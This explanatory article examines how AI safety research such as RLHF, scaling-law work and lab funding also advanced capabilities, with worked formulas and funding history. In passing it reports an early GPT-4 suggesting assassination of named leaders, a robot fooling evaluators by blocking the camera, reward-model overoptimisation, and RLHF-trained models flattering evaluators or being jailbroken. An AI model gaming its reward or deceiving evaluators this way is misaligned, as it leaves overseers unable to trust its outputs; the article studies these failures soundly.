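# Which AI safety research investments turned out to be capability investments

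## What makes research safety work or capability work

The stated purpose of AI safety research is to prevent AI systems from causing harm. The stated purpose of capability research is to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it at lower cost. The same people, computers and techniques often serve both purposes, and commercial products now use several methods that foundations and companies funded as safety work. A capability spillover occurs when safety research improves what AI systems can do or speeds up their development. Researchers disagree about how large these spillovers have been and whether to try to avoid them.

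### From raw text to a product

Most of the disagreement concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers begin with pre-training, in which they train the model to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. The resulting model contains a great deal of information but is awkward to use. If a user asks for the capital of France, it may produce four more geography questions, because quiz questions tend to follow one another in the text it was trained on.

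All the training after that is post-training. Much of it is instruction tuning, which uses examples or people's preferences to train the model to carry out requests. The best-known way of using preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, a separate "reward model" learns to predict which output they prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The company then deploys the model, giving users access and adding filters, monitoring and usage rules.

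Safety research is part of every stage of a model's development. Researchers remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, attack it before release to find its faults, study its inner workings and watch how people use it. Safety and capability work overlap most in post-training. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, point out that developers have used RLHF both to improve models' summaries and to get models to decline harmful requests. They also describe an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that had gone through a round of RLHF for helpfulness but not yet a round for harmlessness, which used the same technique with different preferences. A tester found that this version tried to satisfy every request, "no matter how deranged or heinous". When the tester played an anti-AI radical, the model suggested assassinating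 leaders of the field, by name.

### Purpose, method, team and effect

People who call a project "safety research" may be referring to its purpose, its method, the team that does it or its effect. A project can be safety research in one of these senses but not in another, and this happens more often than the shared term suggests.

Purpose is the easiest to find out, because researchers usually state it, but it is also easy to fake. Guest and colleagues warn that people who want to advance capabilities can describe their proposals as risk reduction to get funding. Even a sincere purpose is weaker evidence than it seems that research is safety work. The forum post *a rocket interpretability analogy* presents two stories that researchers could tell about the same study of a model's internals, either that they are saving the world or that they are building tools that AI companies will use to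 make better products.

In *defining alignment research*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo prefers to judge research by its methods rather than its motives. Alignment is the part of safety research that tries to get AI systems to act as intended. Ngo looks for two properties: attention to a model's worst behaviour rather than its average behaviour, and an effort to understand the cognition inside the model rather than only to shape its outputs. He counts research with both as alignment research and places research with neither at the capability end. Most machine learning improves performance in some narrow domain, and he counts it as neither alignment nor capability research. When a commenter proposed a definition by purpose instead, Ngo replied that a group training a frontier model "to study it" would then count as doing alignment, and that grants would go to people who knew the right phrases.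 His own scheme also has a weakness, since he admits that where each subfield belongs is a matter of judgement.

An accountant can see which team received research money. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) lists a safety team's headcount, computing allotment and data budget among the factors that affect how safely an organisation operates. But the team doesn't determine whether the work is safety or capability work, because a safety team can spend a year improving a product and a product team can fix a dangerous fault.

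A project's effect matters most and is hardest to know. Ngo notes that great research tends to connect fields in ways nobody sees until late, and that people who disagree about the danger also disagree about which effects are good. Sometimes a funder expects a mixed effect from the start. *My team at Open Philanthropy just launched two requests for proposals*, by a staff member of that foundation, describes a plan to fund better measurements of what systems built from language models can do in the real world. The purpose was safety, but the staff member wrote, "I expect this work to shorten timelines to superhuman AI", which makes the grants partly capability investments by their expected effect. The staff member judged this harm smaller than the benefit of informing people and letting precautions take effect at set levels of capability.

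### Four questions and four kinds of gain

An investment can be labeled as safety or capability work by its purpose, which is on record at the time of funding. Its effect can then be investigated, mainly by asking four questions.

1. Why did someone pay for it? Papers and grant announcements from the time are better evidence than later recollection.
2. What capability gain did anyone measure? A benchmark score or a head-to-head comparison counts for more than a story about influence.
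3. Would the gain have come anyway, and when? The difference between what happened and what would have happened without the work is its counterfactual effect. If a method appeared in 2022 and a rival would have found it in 2023, the effect is a year's head start and whatever people built on it in that year. It is not the whole value of the method.
4. What safety benefit remained?

Guest and colleagues argue that companies already have strong reasons to make their systems more useful, so a foundation that funds alignment work that does this may only replace work the companies would have done themselves. In that case, the foundation did little to speed up capabilities or improve safety.

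"Capability gain" can also mean four different things. A model may acquire a new ability. Elicitation may make it better at showing an ability it already had. It may become more useful commercially. The work may also attract investment and competition that speed up progress across the field.

Repeated sampling gives a rough way to tell elicitation of existing ability from new ability. Suppose a pre-trained model solves 20% of a set of mathematics problems on its first try and 70% when given a hundred tries at each. After post-training, it solves 65% on the first try and still 70% in a hundred. The training has mostly made the model more reliable at problems it could already solve. If the hundred-try figure had risen to 90%, the model would have gained new ability. The border is blurry, since an answer that turns up once in a million tries is hardly an ability, and a user may not care which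 kind of gain it is. The definition that Guest and colleagues use doesn't separate the two either, because it counts a system as more capable if it performs better at some set of tasks, or equally well on a wider set. The distinction matters more when asking whether a gain would have happened without the research. Better prompts or a few worked examples can often bring out a hidden ability too, so a gain from elicitation is more likely to have had a substitute.

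A model can become more commercially useful without scoring higher on any test. A company will release a model more widely if it is less likely to embarrass anyone, and Guest and colleagues suggest that progress in explaining models' decisions could help companies satisfy regulators. This adds to the wider race because a more useful model earns more money, which pays for the next, larger training run. Warnings can add to the race too, because an argument that AI could be catastrophic usually includes the claim that it could be extremely powerful. Guest and colleagues observe that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic each began, to varying degrees, out of concern about large-scale risk. They also think that further warnings add little now that AI's potential already gets so much attention. These effects are the hardest to measure, but that doesn't mean they are small.

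### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the performance, money or time that a developer gives up to make a system safer. If the safer system also performs better, the tax is negative. Take three versions of one model, with invented scores:

| Version | Tasks solved out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Pre-trained only | 50 |
| Post-trained to be helpful | 85 |
| Post-trained to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests | 82 |

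The safer model solves three fewer tasks than the version trained only to be helpful, a tax of 3, but 32 more than the pre-trained model, a tax of −32. Both figures are correct, and much of the argument about whether RLHF improved capability overall depends on which baseline people use. The comparison with the helpful version is a better measure of the effect of safety training, because it leaves out the training that only made the model useful. The financial tax should be counted separately. If teaching the refusals added $2 million to a $100 million project, that tax was 2%, regardless of the scores.

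Whether a safety measure's tax is positive or negative matters because companies compete. A firm under pressure may skip a measure that drives away customers, but it will adopt one that attracts them. A negative tax therefore makes adoption more likely, but it is also, by definition, a capability spillover.

### Whether to avoid spillovers

One response is to aim for differential progress, which means advancing safety faster than capability. *Safety and General Capabilities*, a section of the textbook by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, describes the broader idea as accelerating safety features while slowing the development of more dangerous ones. This is hard to apply because safety and capability have no common unit. Even a project that advances safety more than capability can reduce the time left for safety work. If some safety problem needs ten years of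 consecutive work, a project that contributes a lot to safety but brings powerful AI a year closer may still leave the world worse prepared.

Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that safety researchers should try to minimize capability spillovers. A more intelligent model makes fewer mistakes, but it can also do more damage if its goals or its users are bad. Safety scores often rise with general ability, so a researcher who raises one by making the model generally smarter has not clearly reduced the risk. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to report how a method affects both its safety goal and stand-ins for general ability, such as reward in Atari games or accuracy on ImageNet, an image-recognition test. Ideally, the safety score improves while the general scores stay the same.

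This rule excludes a lot of work because it defines general capabilities broadly. Hendrycks and Mazeika supply a worksheet for applying it, and a completed copy in *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) includes "executing clear instructions, helpfulness, informativeness, reasoning, planning" among general capabilities. By that definition, instruction tuning is capability work, whatever its developers intended. Learning from users' preferences is suspect too, because users prefer smarter models. Hendrycks and Mazeika would have researchers model lasting human values instead. In work on truthfulness, they favour honesty and calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right) over accuracy.

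They anticipate the objection that safety researchers must advance capabilities to study the dangers of advanced systems. They answer that many neglected problems do not require this, and that the rest of the field will advance capabilities anyway. Guest and colleagues make a milder recommendation, that funders should spend public-interest money first on work that reduces large-scale risk the most relative to the usefulness it adds, and move on to more mixed projects as the budget grows.

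The opposing view is that avoiding spillovers would rule out most of the work worth doing. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, an essay written partly to interest capability researchers in alignment, lists topics that advance both fields, including human feedback, feedback from AI models, rewards for each step of a solution, interpretability and evaluation. The list covers nearly everything that safety teams in AI companies do. Ngo gives a more fundamental reason to expect the overlap. Physicists who studied the motions of the stars found laws that also apply to everything on earth, and he argues that a real advance in understanding neural networks should be just as hard to confine to one use. He also reports that Paul Christiano has defended research on RLHF, while Eliezer Yudkowsky considers most existing alignment research useless or harmful.

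Whether research counts as safety or capability work depends largely on how much safety researchers' contributions speed up capabilities progress, which nobody has measured well. Guest and colleagues doubt that accidental insights add much, given how many people pursue capabilities on purpose. They put more weight on the effect of alignment work that makes existing products more useful.

A 2024 survey is the best available evidence of what alignment researchers think. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports answers from about 125 of them, collected for AE Studio, a company with its own alignment programme. Respondents rated their agreement with statements on a five-point scale, then predicted how the community would answer. They generally disagreed that "Alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not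 be done" and that "Advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals." They also wrongly predicted that their colleagues would see the two kinds of work as incompatible.

Berg and colleagues recruited almost everyone through a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter on a longer write-up, *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, suspected that this had drawn in junior people with time to spare. AE Studio reasonably replied that about 80% of the sample, roughly 100 people, were receiving funding for their work, and that about 75% had been doing it for more than a year.

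The wording is a bigger problem. "Some probability" includes one chance in a million, and "mutually exclusive" allows no overlap at all, so even a supporter of the strict rule could have disagreed with both statements. Hendrycks and Mazeika deny that safety research is at odds with capability research, and they warn against setting one against the other. Berg and colleagues infer that researchers think capabilities are advancing too fast for alignment work to add much, but neither statement was about that, and more than 60% of the same sample supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development.

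## Learning from human preferences, 2017 to 2020

RLHF in its modern form began as a joint project of the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, which published it in June 2017. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, so someone must write a rule that assigns the reward. In a video game, the rule can use the score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg, for which a rule is much harder to write. A programmer can write a rough rule, but a system trained hard on a rough rule often satisfies it without doing the task.

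Both teams described this as a safety problem. *Learning from human preferences* (Amodei, Christiano and Ray, 2017), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, says that getting a complex goal slightly wrong "can lead to undesirable and even dangerous behavior". DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) stresses that people need a way to tell a system what they don't want as well as what they do.

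The researchers were also open about a capability motive. Christiano and colleagues wrote on their first page that solving the problem would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL". Two years later, OpenAI researchers applied the method to language. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) called this work important "both from a capability and safety perspective". It argued that more ambitious safety schemes, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, would need models that learn from people through language.

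### How the method works

A system can learn a task by imitating people who can perform it, but nobody can steer a robot with many joints and a nonhuman body through a backflip. People can still recognize a good backflip, but they can't watch every attempt, because training takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a second network to predict people's judgments, and used its predictions in place of most human judgments.

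People compared short video clips in the 2017 experiments and pieces of text in the later ones. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons over numerical scores because people made them more consistently. Ziegler and colleagues tried ratings from 1 to 10 but found that labellers' standards drifted as the model changed.

The second network, the reward model, gives each output a score r. The researchers turn scores into predicted choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952:

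P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Suppose the reward model gives summary A a score of 2 and summary B a score of 1. The formula predicts that a person will choose A with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Training minimizes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. The loss is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B. Training shifts the scores more when the person picks B, because the model gave that choice a lower probability. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction.

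In the last step, reinforcement learning trains the original system, now called the policy, to raise its scores. The robots and game players of 2017 started from random behaviour and had nothing to preserve. A language model starts out writing fluent text, and it can lose that fluency while chasing a high score. When Ziegler and colleagues rewarded a model for positive sentiment and nothing else, it produced strings like "flowed instantly easily easily easily!" They prevented this by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

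R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the output, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to that output, and ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model gave it. β sets the size of the penalty for drifting from the original model. The logarithm, averaged over the outputs of the model in training, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

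Continuing the example, suppose β is 0.1, the value that Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, and training has made summary A 22,000 times as likely as it was under the original model. The logarithm of 22,000 is about 10, so the penalty is 1 and A's reward falls from 2 to 1. If B is exactly as likely as before, its reward is also 1, and training no longer favours A over B. A 40-word summary becomes 22,000 times as likely when the probability of each word rises by only 28%.

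### Robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues first tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. These already had reward functions, which the researchers hid from the system. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task, then compared pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds, taking three to five seconds per pair.

With 700 human comparisons per task, the robots nearly matched robots trained on the true reward. The Atari results, from 5,500 comparisons per game, were less consistent. In the driving game Enduro, the system trained on human feedback beat a standard learning algorithm because people gave credit for any progress towards passing other cars. In Qbert, the system never got beyond the first level. Each result with real human feedback came from a single training run, so these experiments are better evidence that the method can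 work than that it works reliably.

A simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, a task with no ready-made reward function, from about 900 human comparisons. One of the researchers made them in less than an hour. OpenAI staff also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, but it produced a clumsier flip. For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues estimated that the feedback cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, and the computing about $25.

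Some of the failures were early examples of problems that still affect RLHF. When the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training, a Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and kept up the same rally indefinitely. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera. The evaluators approved because they couldn't judge depth from the picture, and the robot appeared to be holding the object.

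### Text style and summaries

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). In one experiment, the model wrote four continuations of a passage from a book, and labellers picked the happiest or the most vividly descriptive. After training on 5,000 of these choices, people preferred the new model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Training on another 15,000 choices did not clearly improve the results.

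Summaries went less well. After training on 60,000 labels, the model mostly copied, lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for posts on the forum Reddit and 98% for news articles. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news, but labellers slightly preferred the even simpler method of taking the first three sentences of the text.

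Copying did keep most of the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 from each source and found 26 and 29 accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human summaries. They also suspected that labellers were using copying as a quick test of accuracy. If so, the model had learned the labellers' shortcut rather than what makes a good summary. One night, a programming error reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty. The model still wrote fluent English but learned to produce the text people rated lowest, which was sexually explicit. The researchers were asleep and did not notice until they woke up.

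A year later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) fixed much of this with larger models and better data. The team trained the labellers carefully, answered their questions in a shared chat room and checked their work throughout. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. The team released almost 65,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries.

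"Learning to summarize from human feedback" (2020) measured success by how often people preferred a model's summary of a Reddit post to the one written by the post's author. A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on feedback won 61% of the time, while a model ten times its size, trained only to imitate human summaries, won 43%. The feedback models also summarized news articles well, though their summary training had used only Reddit posts. A 6.7-billion-parameter version did almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries.

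Two things weaken the comparison. Feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries, and length accounted for about a third of their lead over imitation at 6.7 billion parameters. Training them also took thousands of hours of labelling and, for the larger model, about 320 days of processor time for reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford an equal amount of high-quality human-written summaries for the imitation model, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning from comparisons and how much from spending a lot on careful human data.

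"Learning to summarize from human feedback" measured the effect of training too heavily against the reward model. As training continued, people liked the summaries more at first, then less, while the predicted scores kept rising. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

### The capability gains by 2020

These experiments produced different kinds of gain. The backflip was a new ability, since the robot began with random movements, though it could also learn the backflip from the hand-written reward. The style results look more like elicitation, because GPT-2 could already write a cheerful sentence and needed only a few thousand human choices to do so regularly.

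The 2020 summarization result is the clearest example of spillover from safety research to capabilities. A company that can get better summaries from a model a tenth of the size saves money every time it runs the model. Compared with imitation training, human feedback had a negative alignment tax on this task, meaning that it improved performance. But this was only one task, and people preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model to the smaller one, so feedback added to the benefits of scale rather than replacing them.

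Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the method could apply to any task where people can compare samples, such as dialogue, translation and question answering. They warned that others could use it to make models more persuasive or manipulative, and that many people could lose their jobs to better automation.

### Whether it would have appeared anyway

Little in the basic method was new in 2017. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces its roots to revealed preference theory, the part of economics that infers what people want from what they choose. Search engine researchers had long fitted ranking models to users' clicks, and Stiennon and colleagues credit that field with the approach behind their reward model. In the late 2000s, a system called TAMER learned a reward model from a person's ratings of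 a software agent's actions. Christiano and colleagues say that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as papers that Riad Akrour's group published in 2012 and 2014, and they describe their own contribution as scaling it up to deep neural networks and much harder tasks.

Researchers outside safety were also moving towards training language models on human preferences. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, trained chat models on signs of approval in people's replies and used a KL penalty to keep them close to a pre-trained model. Ziegler and colleagues say they took the penalty from this line of work.

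The closest parallel, *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019), came from the Technical University of Darmstadt and Bar-Ilan University in the same month as the paper by Ziegler and colleagues. ROUGE, the standard automatic score for summaries, counts the word sequences a summary shares with a human-written one. Böhm and colleagues found that more than half of the summaries with good ROUGE scores were not good according to human raters. So they fitted a reward model to existing ratings of 2,500 summaries, which worked best with the same pairwise formula, and used it to train summarizers by reinforcement learning. People rated the resulting summaries above those of the best existing systems. Böhm and colleagues wanted to improve summaries and gave no safety motive.

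RLHF for language models would therefore very likely have existed without the safety teams, since a small version already did by September 2019. The parallel work may not be fully independent, because Casper and colleagues credit the 2017 paper with a key role in drawing the field's attention to human feedback. Still, Böhm and colleagues were solving a problem that was well known in their own field.

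The large-scale version is harder to judge. Böhm and colleagues had ratings of 2,500 summaries and left their pre-trained language model unchanged because they had so little data. Stiennon and colleagues had 25 times as many judgments, GPT-3-style models, and an employer willing to pay for months of work on labelling quality. Few organizations could have done the same in 2020, and those that could would have needed a reason to try before anyone had shown that it was worthwhile. The safety teams probably made the method work at scale sooner than others would have. Any estimate of how much sooner is a guess, but a few years seems more plausible than a decade, given how many groups were already close.

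### Simpler successors and remaining limits

RLHF became a standard part of building a chatbot after OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT and ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook that Lambert was still revising in November 2026, now divides post-training into three stages, which are instruction tuning on example answers, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. RLHF is the dominant method in the second stage. Lambert, who has trained many open models, thinks this stage mostly affects style and subtle preferences and gives a smaller boost to capabilities. Reinforcement learning takes a growing share of the computing power used to train leading models, and he thinks most current innovation is in the kind with checkable rewards.

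Many developers have also replaced RLHF itself with something simpler. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which dates from May 2023, removes both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It relies on a piece of mathematics that Ziegler and colleagues had used to check their training. For any reward r, the policy that does best under the KL penalty is

π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

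This relation also works in reverse, so the reward that a policy is best suited to can be calculated from the policy's drift from the original model. In the earlier example, with β at 0.1, a 22,000-fold shift towards A corresponds to the one-point gap in reward between A and B. A developer can therefore replace r in the Bradley-Terry formula with β × log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)] and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

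DPO had little impact until the autumn of 2023, when developers found that it needed a lower learning rate (smaller adjustments at each step). It then dominated open models through 2024, though Lambert reports that reinforcement learning still gives better results for developers who can afford the infrastructure. DPO's derivation starts from the RLHF objective, so it is weak evidence that the field could have managed without RLHF.

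Simpler mathematics doesn't remove RLHF's problems as a safety method. Casper and colleagues separate problems that better practice could fix, such as careless or unrepresentative labellers, from those that would require a different method. They put people's capacity to be misled in the second group. Training rewards what evaluators approve of, so a model can be rewarded for sounding confident when it is wrong or for telling evaluators what they want to hear. They say that RLHF can make such flattery worse in some cases, but that nobody knows how much of it RLHF causes. They also point out that models trained with RLHF still revealed private information, made things up and were jailbroken by prompts designed to get around their restrictions.

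People also judge difficult work badly, even when they are honest and have plenty of time. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which evaluators with no time limit missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues had said they were particularly interested in tasks where people can't easily judge the output. One approach they suggested was to train other AI systems to help.

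## Language-model scaling and safety funding for laboratories

The preference-learning experiments of 2019 and 2020 needed language models that could already write well, and some of the same researchers were building them. At OpenAI, people who worked on safety helped produce GPT-2 in 2019, then a paper on scaling laws and the much larger GPT-3 in 2020. Funders worried about AI risk supported OpenAI from 2017. They also paid for much of the early growth of Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff started in 2021. Larger models are generally more capable, so the case for counting this as safety spending depends on what safety researchers could do with them.

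### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), the money was general support, so OpenAI did not have to spend it on safety. The foundation received no shares. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other member, began overseeing the organization's safety and governance work.

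OpenAI had originally asked about funding for safety research, and the foundation proposed this broader partnership instead. The foundation knew that most of OpenAI's work was "on advancing the state of the art in technical AI research", which was part of the appeal. It wanted to be close to one of the few organizations that employed top researchers and were trying to build transformative AI, and it thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best. It expected OpenAI to have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk if such AI arrived within 20 years.

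The foundation also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all of its other AI safety grants combined. He suspected that OpenAI wanted the endorsement of a leading safety funder more than the cash. The cash probably did little for capabilities, since OpenAI had other large donors and Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. The endorsement may have made OpenAI more attractive to researchers who worried about AI, but that effect is much harder to measure.

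### A formula for the return on scale

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that the model had some ability to answer questions, summarize and translate without being trained for those tasks. OpenAI expected more computing power and data to improve the model further, but did not say by how much.

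Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out how much. They trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and measured each one's loss. A model reads text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text. With enough data and training, the loss depended on the number of parameters, N:

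L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the size of GPT-2, the formula gives a loss of 2.30, which means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 10%. For 175 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3, the loss is 1.60 and the probability is about 20%. So making the model 117 times larger roughly doubles the probability it gives the correct token. Each doubling in size lowers the loss by only 5%, but Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend ending.

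A similar formula relates loss to computing power. Ten times as much computing lowers the loss by about 11% if developers divide it well between a larger model and more data. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of the added computing for size, with a model about 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links this advice to the development of large models such as GPT-3. DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that the advice gave too little weight to data, but also that loss falls predictably with scale.

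These formulas made a large training run a less risky investment, because a company could train a series of small, cheap models, fit a curve to their results and estimate the loss of a larger model before paying for it. That mattered for GPT-3, which took several thousand petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with tens for GPT-2. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations per second.) *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) credits Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with initially predicting that a giant language model would keep improving, and the trend largely held.

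The formulas did not predict what the model could do. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that loss was extremely predictable but specific abilities, such as arithmetic, could appear abruptly. He compared this to knowing the average weather but not the weather on a particular day.

GPT-3's main new strength was learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it answered 64.3% of questions correctly with only an instruction and 71.2% with examples. The second score was higher than those of models trained specifically for the test that also answered from memory. GPT-3 still did poorly on some tests of reading and inference. Most of the improvement over GPT-2 was new ability rather than elicitation. OpenAI later built InstructGPT from GPT-3.

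### How far safety staff led the work

Amodei had started a safety team at OpenAI. According to his website as of July 2026, he also led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3, though the evidence is stronger for GPT-3.

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), the GPT-2 paper, lists Alec Radford first among six authors, with Amodei and Ilya Sutskever last. Radford had also built the first GPT, and Amodei told Patel that this model had convinced him to scale up language models. Concern about harm had a more visible effect on GPT-2's release. OpenAI at first withheld the full model because people might use it to produce deceptive or abusive text, and published larger versions in stages. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the full model.

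Kaplan, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, and McCandlish led the scaling-law research, while Amodei "provided guidance throughout the project". All three later co-founded Anthropic, as did Tom Brown, another of the ten authors. In *Building Anthropic*, a conversation among the founders that Anthropic released in 2024, one of them said that the scaling research was part of the safety team's work, and that the team had hoped forecasts of AI progress would get people to take the team and safety seriously. Amodei agreed.

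Brown and colleagues write in the GPT-3 paper that "Dario Amodei designed and led the research." Seven people built the large models and the training systems, and four of them, including Amodei, had also worked on the 2019 experiments that trained GPT-2 on human preferences. Brown and colleagues also thank Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, two other safety researchers, for early discussions of scaling. But GPT-3 had 31 authors, many of whom did not work on safety, and Sutskever had long argued for larger models. Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president of research by the time he left, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021), so his job went well beyond safety.

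In the founders' conversation, Amodei said that "the whole reason for scaling these models up" was that smaller ones were not smart enough for RLHF. His remarks at the time give this some support, since he told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough to discuss human values and preferences with people. However, the introductions to the scaling-law and GPT-3 papers don't give this reason. The GPT-3 paper's main aim was a model that could take on new tasks without thousands of labelled examples for each, which is a capability goal.

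RLHF also didn't need a model as large as GPT-3. The successful 2020 summarization experiments used models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. Safety researchers joined the scaling work because they wanted to try RLHF on better models, but that is a weaker explanation for scaling to 175 billion parameters.

### Safety investors and Anthropic

Daniela Amodei told the podcaster Lucas Perry that Anthropic began in early 2021 with seven people from OpenAI. Her brother Dario told Fortune (2023) that the group believed two things more strongly than most of their colleagues did. They thought models would keep improving with more computing power, almost without limit, and that scale alone would not give a model good values, so alignment needed separate work.

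Anthropic announced its first large funding round, of $124 million, in May 2021 (Anthropic, 2021). Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long funded work on existential risk, led the round. Other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supports Open Philanthropy, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Sam Bankman-Fried led a second round of $580 million in 2022, months before his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed. Tallinn also invested in that round.

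These investors received shares, so they could profit from Anthropic's success in a way Open Philanthropy could not from OpenAI's. Both announcements gave safety as the purpose, but the plans depended on building large models. The first listed GPT-3 and scaling laws among the team's past work, and in it Amodei said the goal was research to build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems". In the second, Anthropic said it planned to build large-scale infrastructure for studying and improving the safety of models that need a lot of computing power. The same computers could reasonably have been counted as a safety expense or a capability expense.

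### The case for working at the frontier

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the fullest argument that safety researchers need frontier models, the most capable ones. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods don't work on weaker models. Researchers also need to see how well these methods work as models grow. Anthropic expects that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will need large models to prove it.

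Amodei told Patel that he and his colleagues at OpenAI had written in 2018 about safety methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, but that the quality of the models had held back attempts to use them. A judge learns little from a debate between incoherent models. Amodei thought that inventing a method was a small part of the work, and that researchers learned much more by trying it and seeing what went wrong.

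This is a good reason for safety researchers to have access to large models, but a weaker reason for them to build the first one, since they could wait for another company's model and ask to study it. Anthropic answers that staying far behind the frontier would dramatically slow vital research. Amodei conceded that less advanced models would have some value, but doubted they would have much.

Anthropic's founders also want careful developers at the frontier because rivals have a reason to copy a company that does well while taking safety seriously. The founders call this a "race to the top". But the company has to keep up with its rivals to have this influence, which can speed up the race it hopes to make safer. Anthropic accepted that this was a difficult trade-off and described two precautions. It generally did not publish its capability research, and it trained the first version of Claude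 in spring 2022 but kept it for safety research until the gap with public models had narrowed.

### Whether it sped up the field

Critics in the safety community argue that Amodei's group made the danger worse by showing that enormous training runs were worth paying for, publishing the method and then starting another company to compete. The usual reply is that others would have scaled up anyway.

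Other companies were also building models larger than GPT-2. Brown and colleagues list an 8-billion-parameter model from Nvidia and an 11-billion-parameter model from Google, both from 2019, and a 17-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, from February 2020. The largest models had therefore grown about elevenfold in a year. At that rate, another company would have reached 175 billion parameters in early 2021, roughly nine months after OpenAI did. This is a crude estimate, because it assumes that companies would have kept paying for such steep increases.

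Brown and colleagues cite earlier studies that found trends similar to the scaling laws, the first from 2017. Baidu, the Chinese technology company, had a scaling-law group that grew out of its speech-recognition work, where Amodei had first noticed the pattern.

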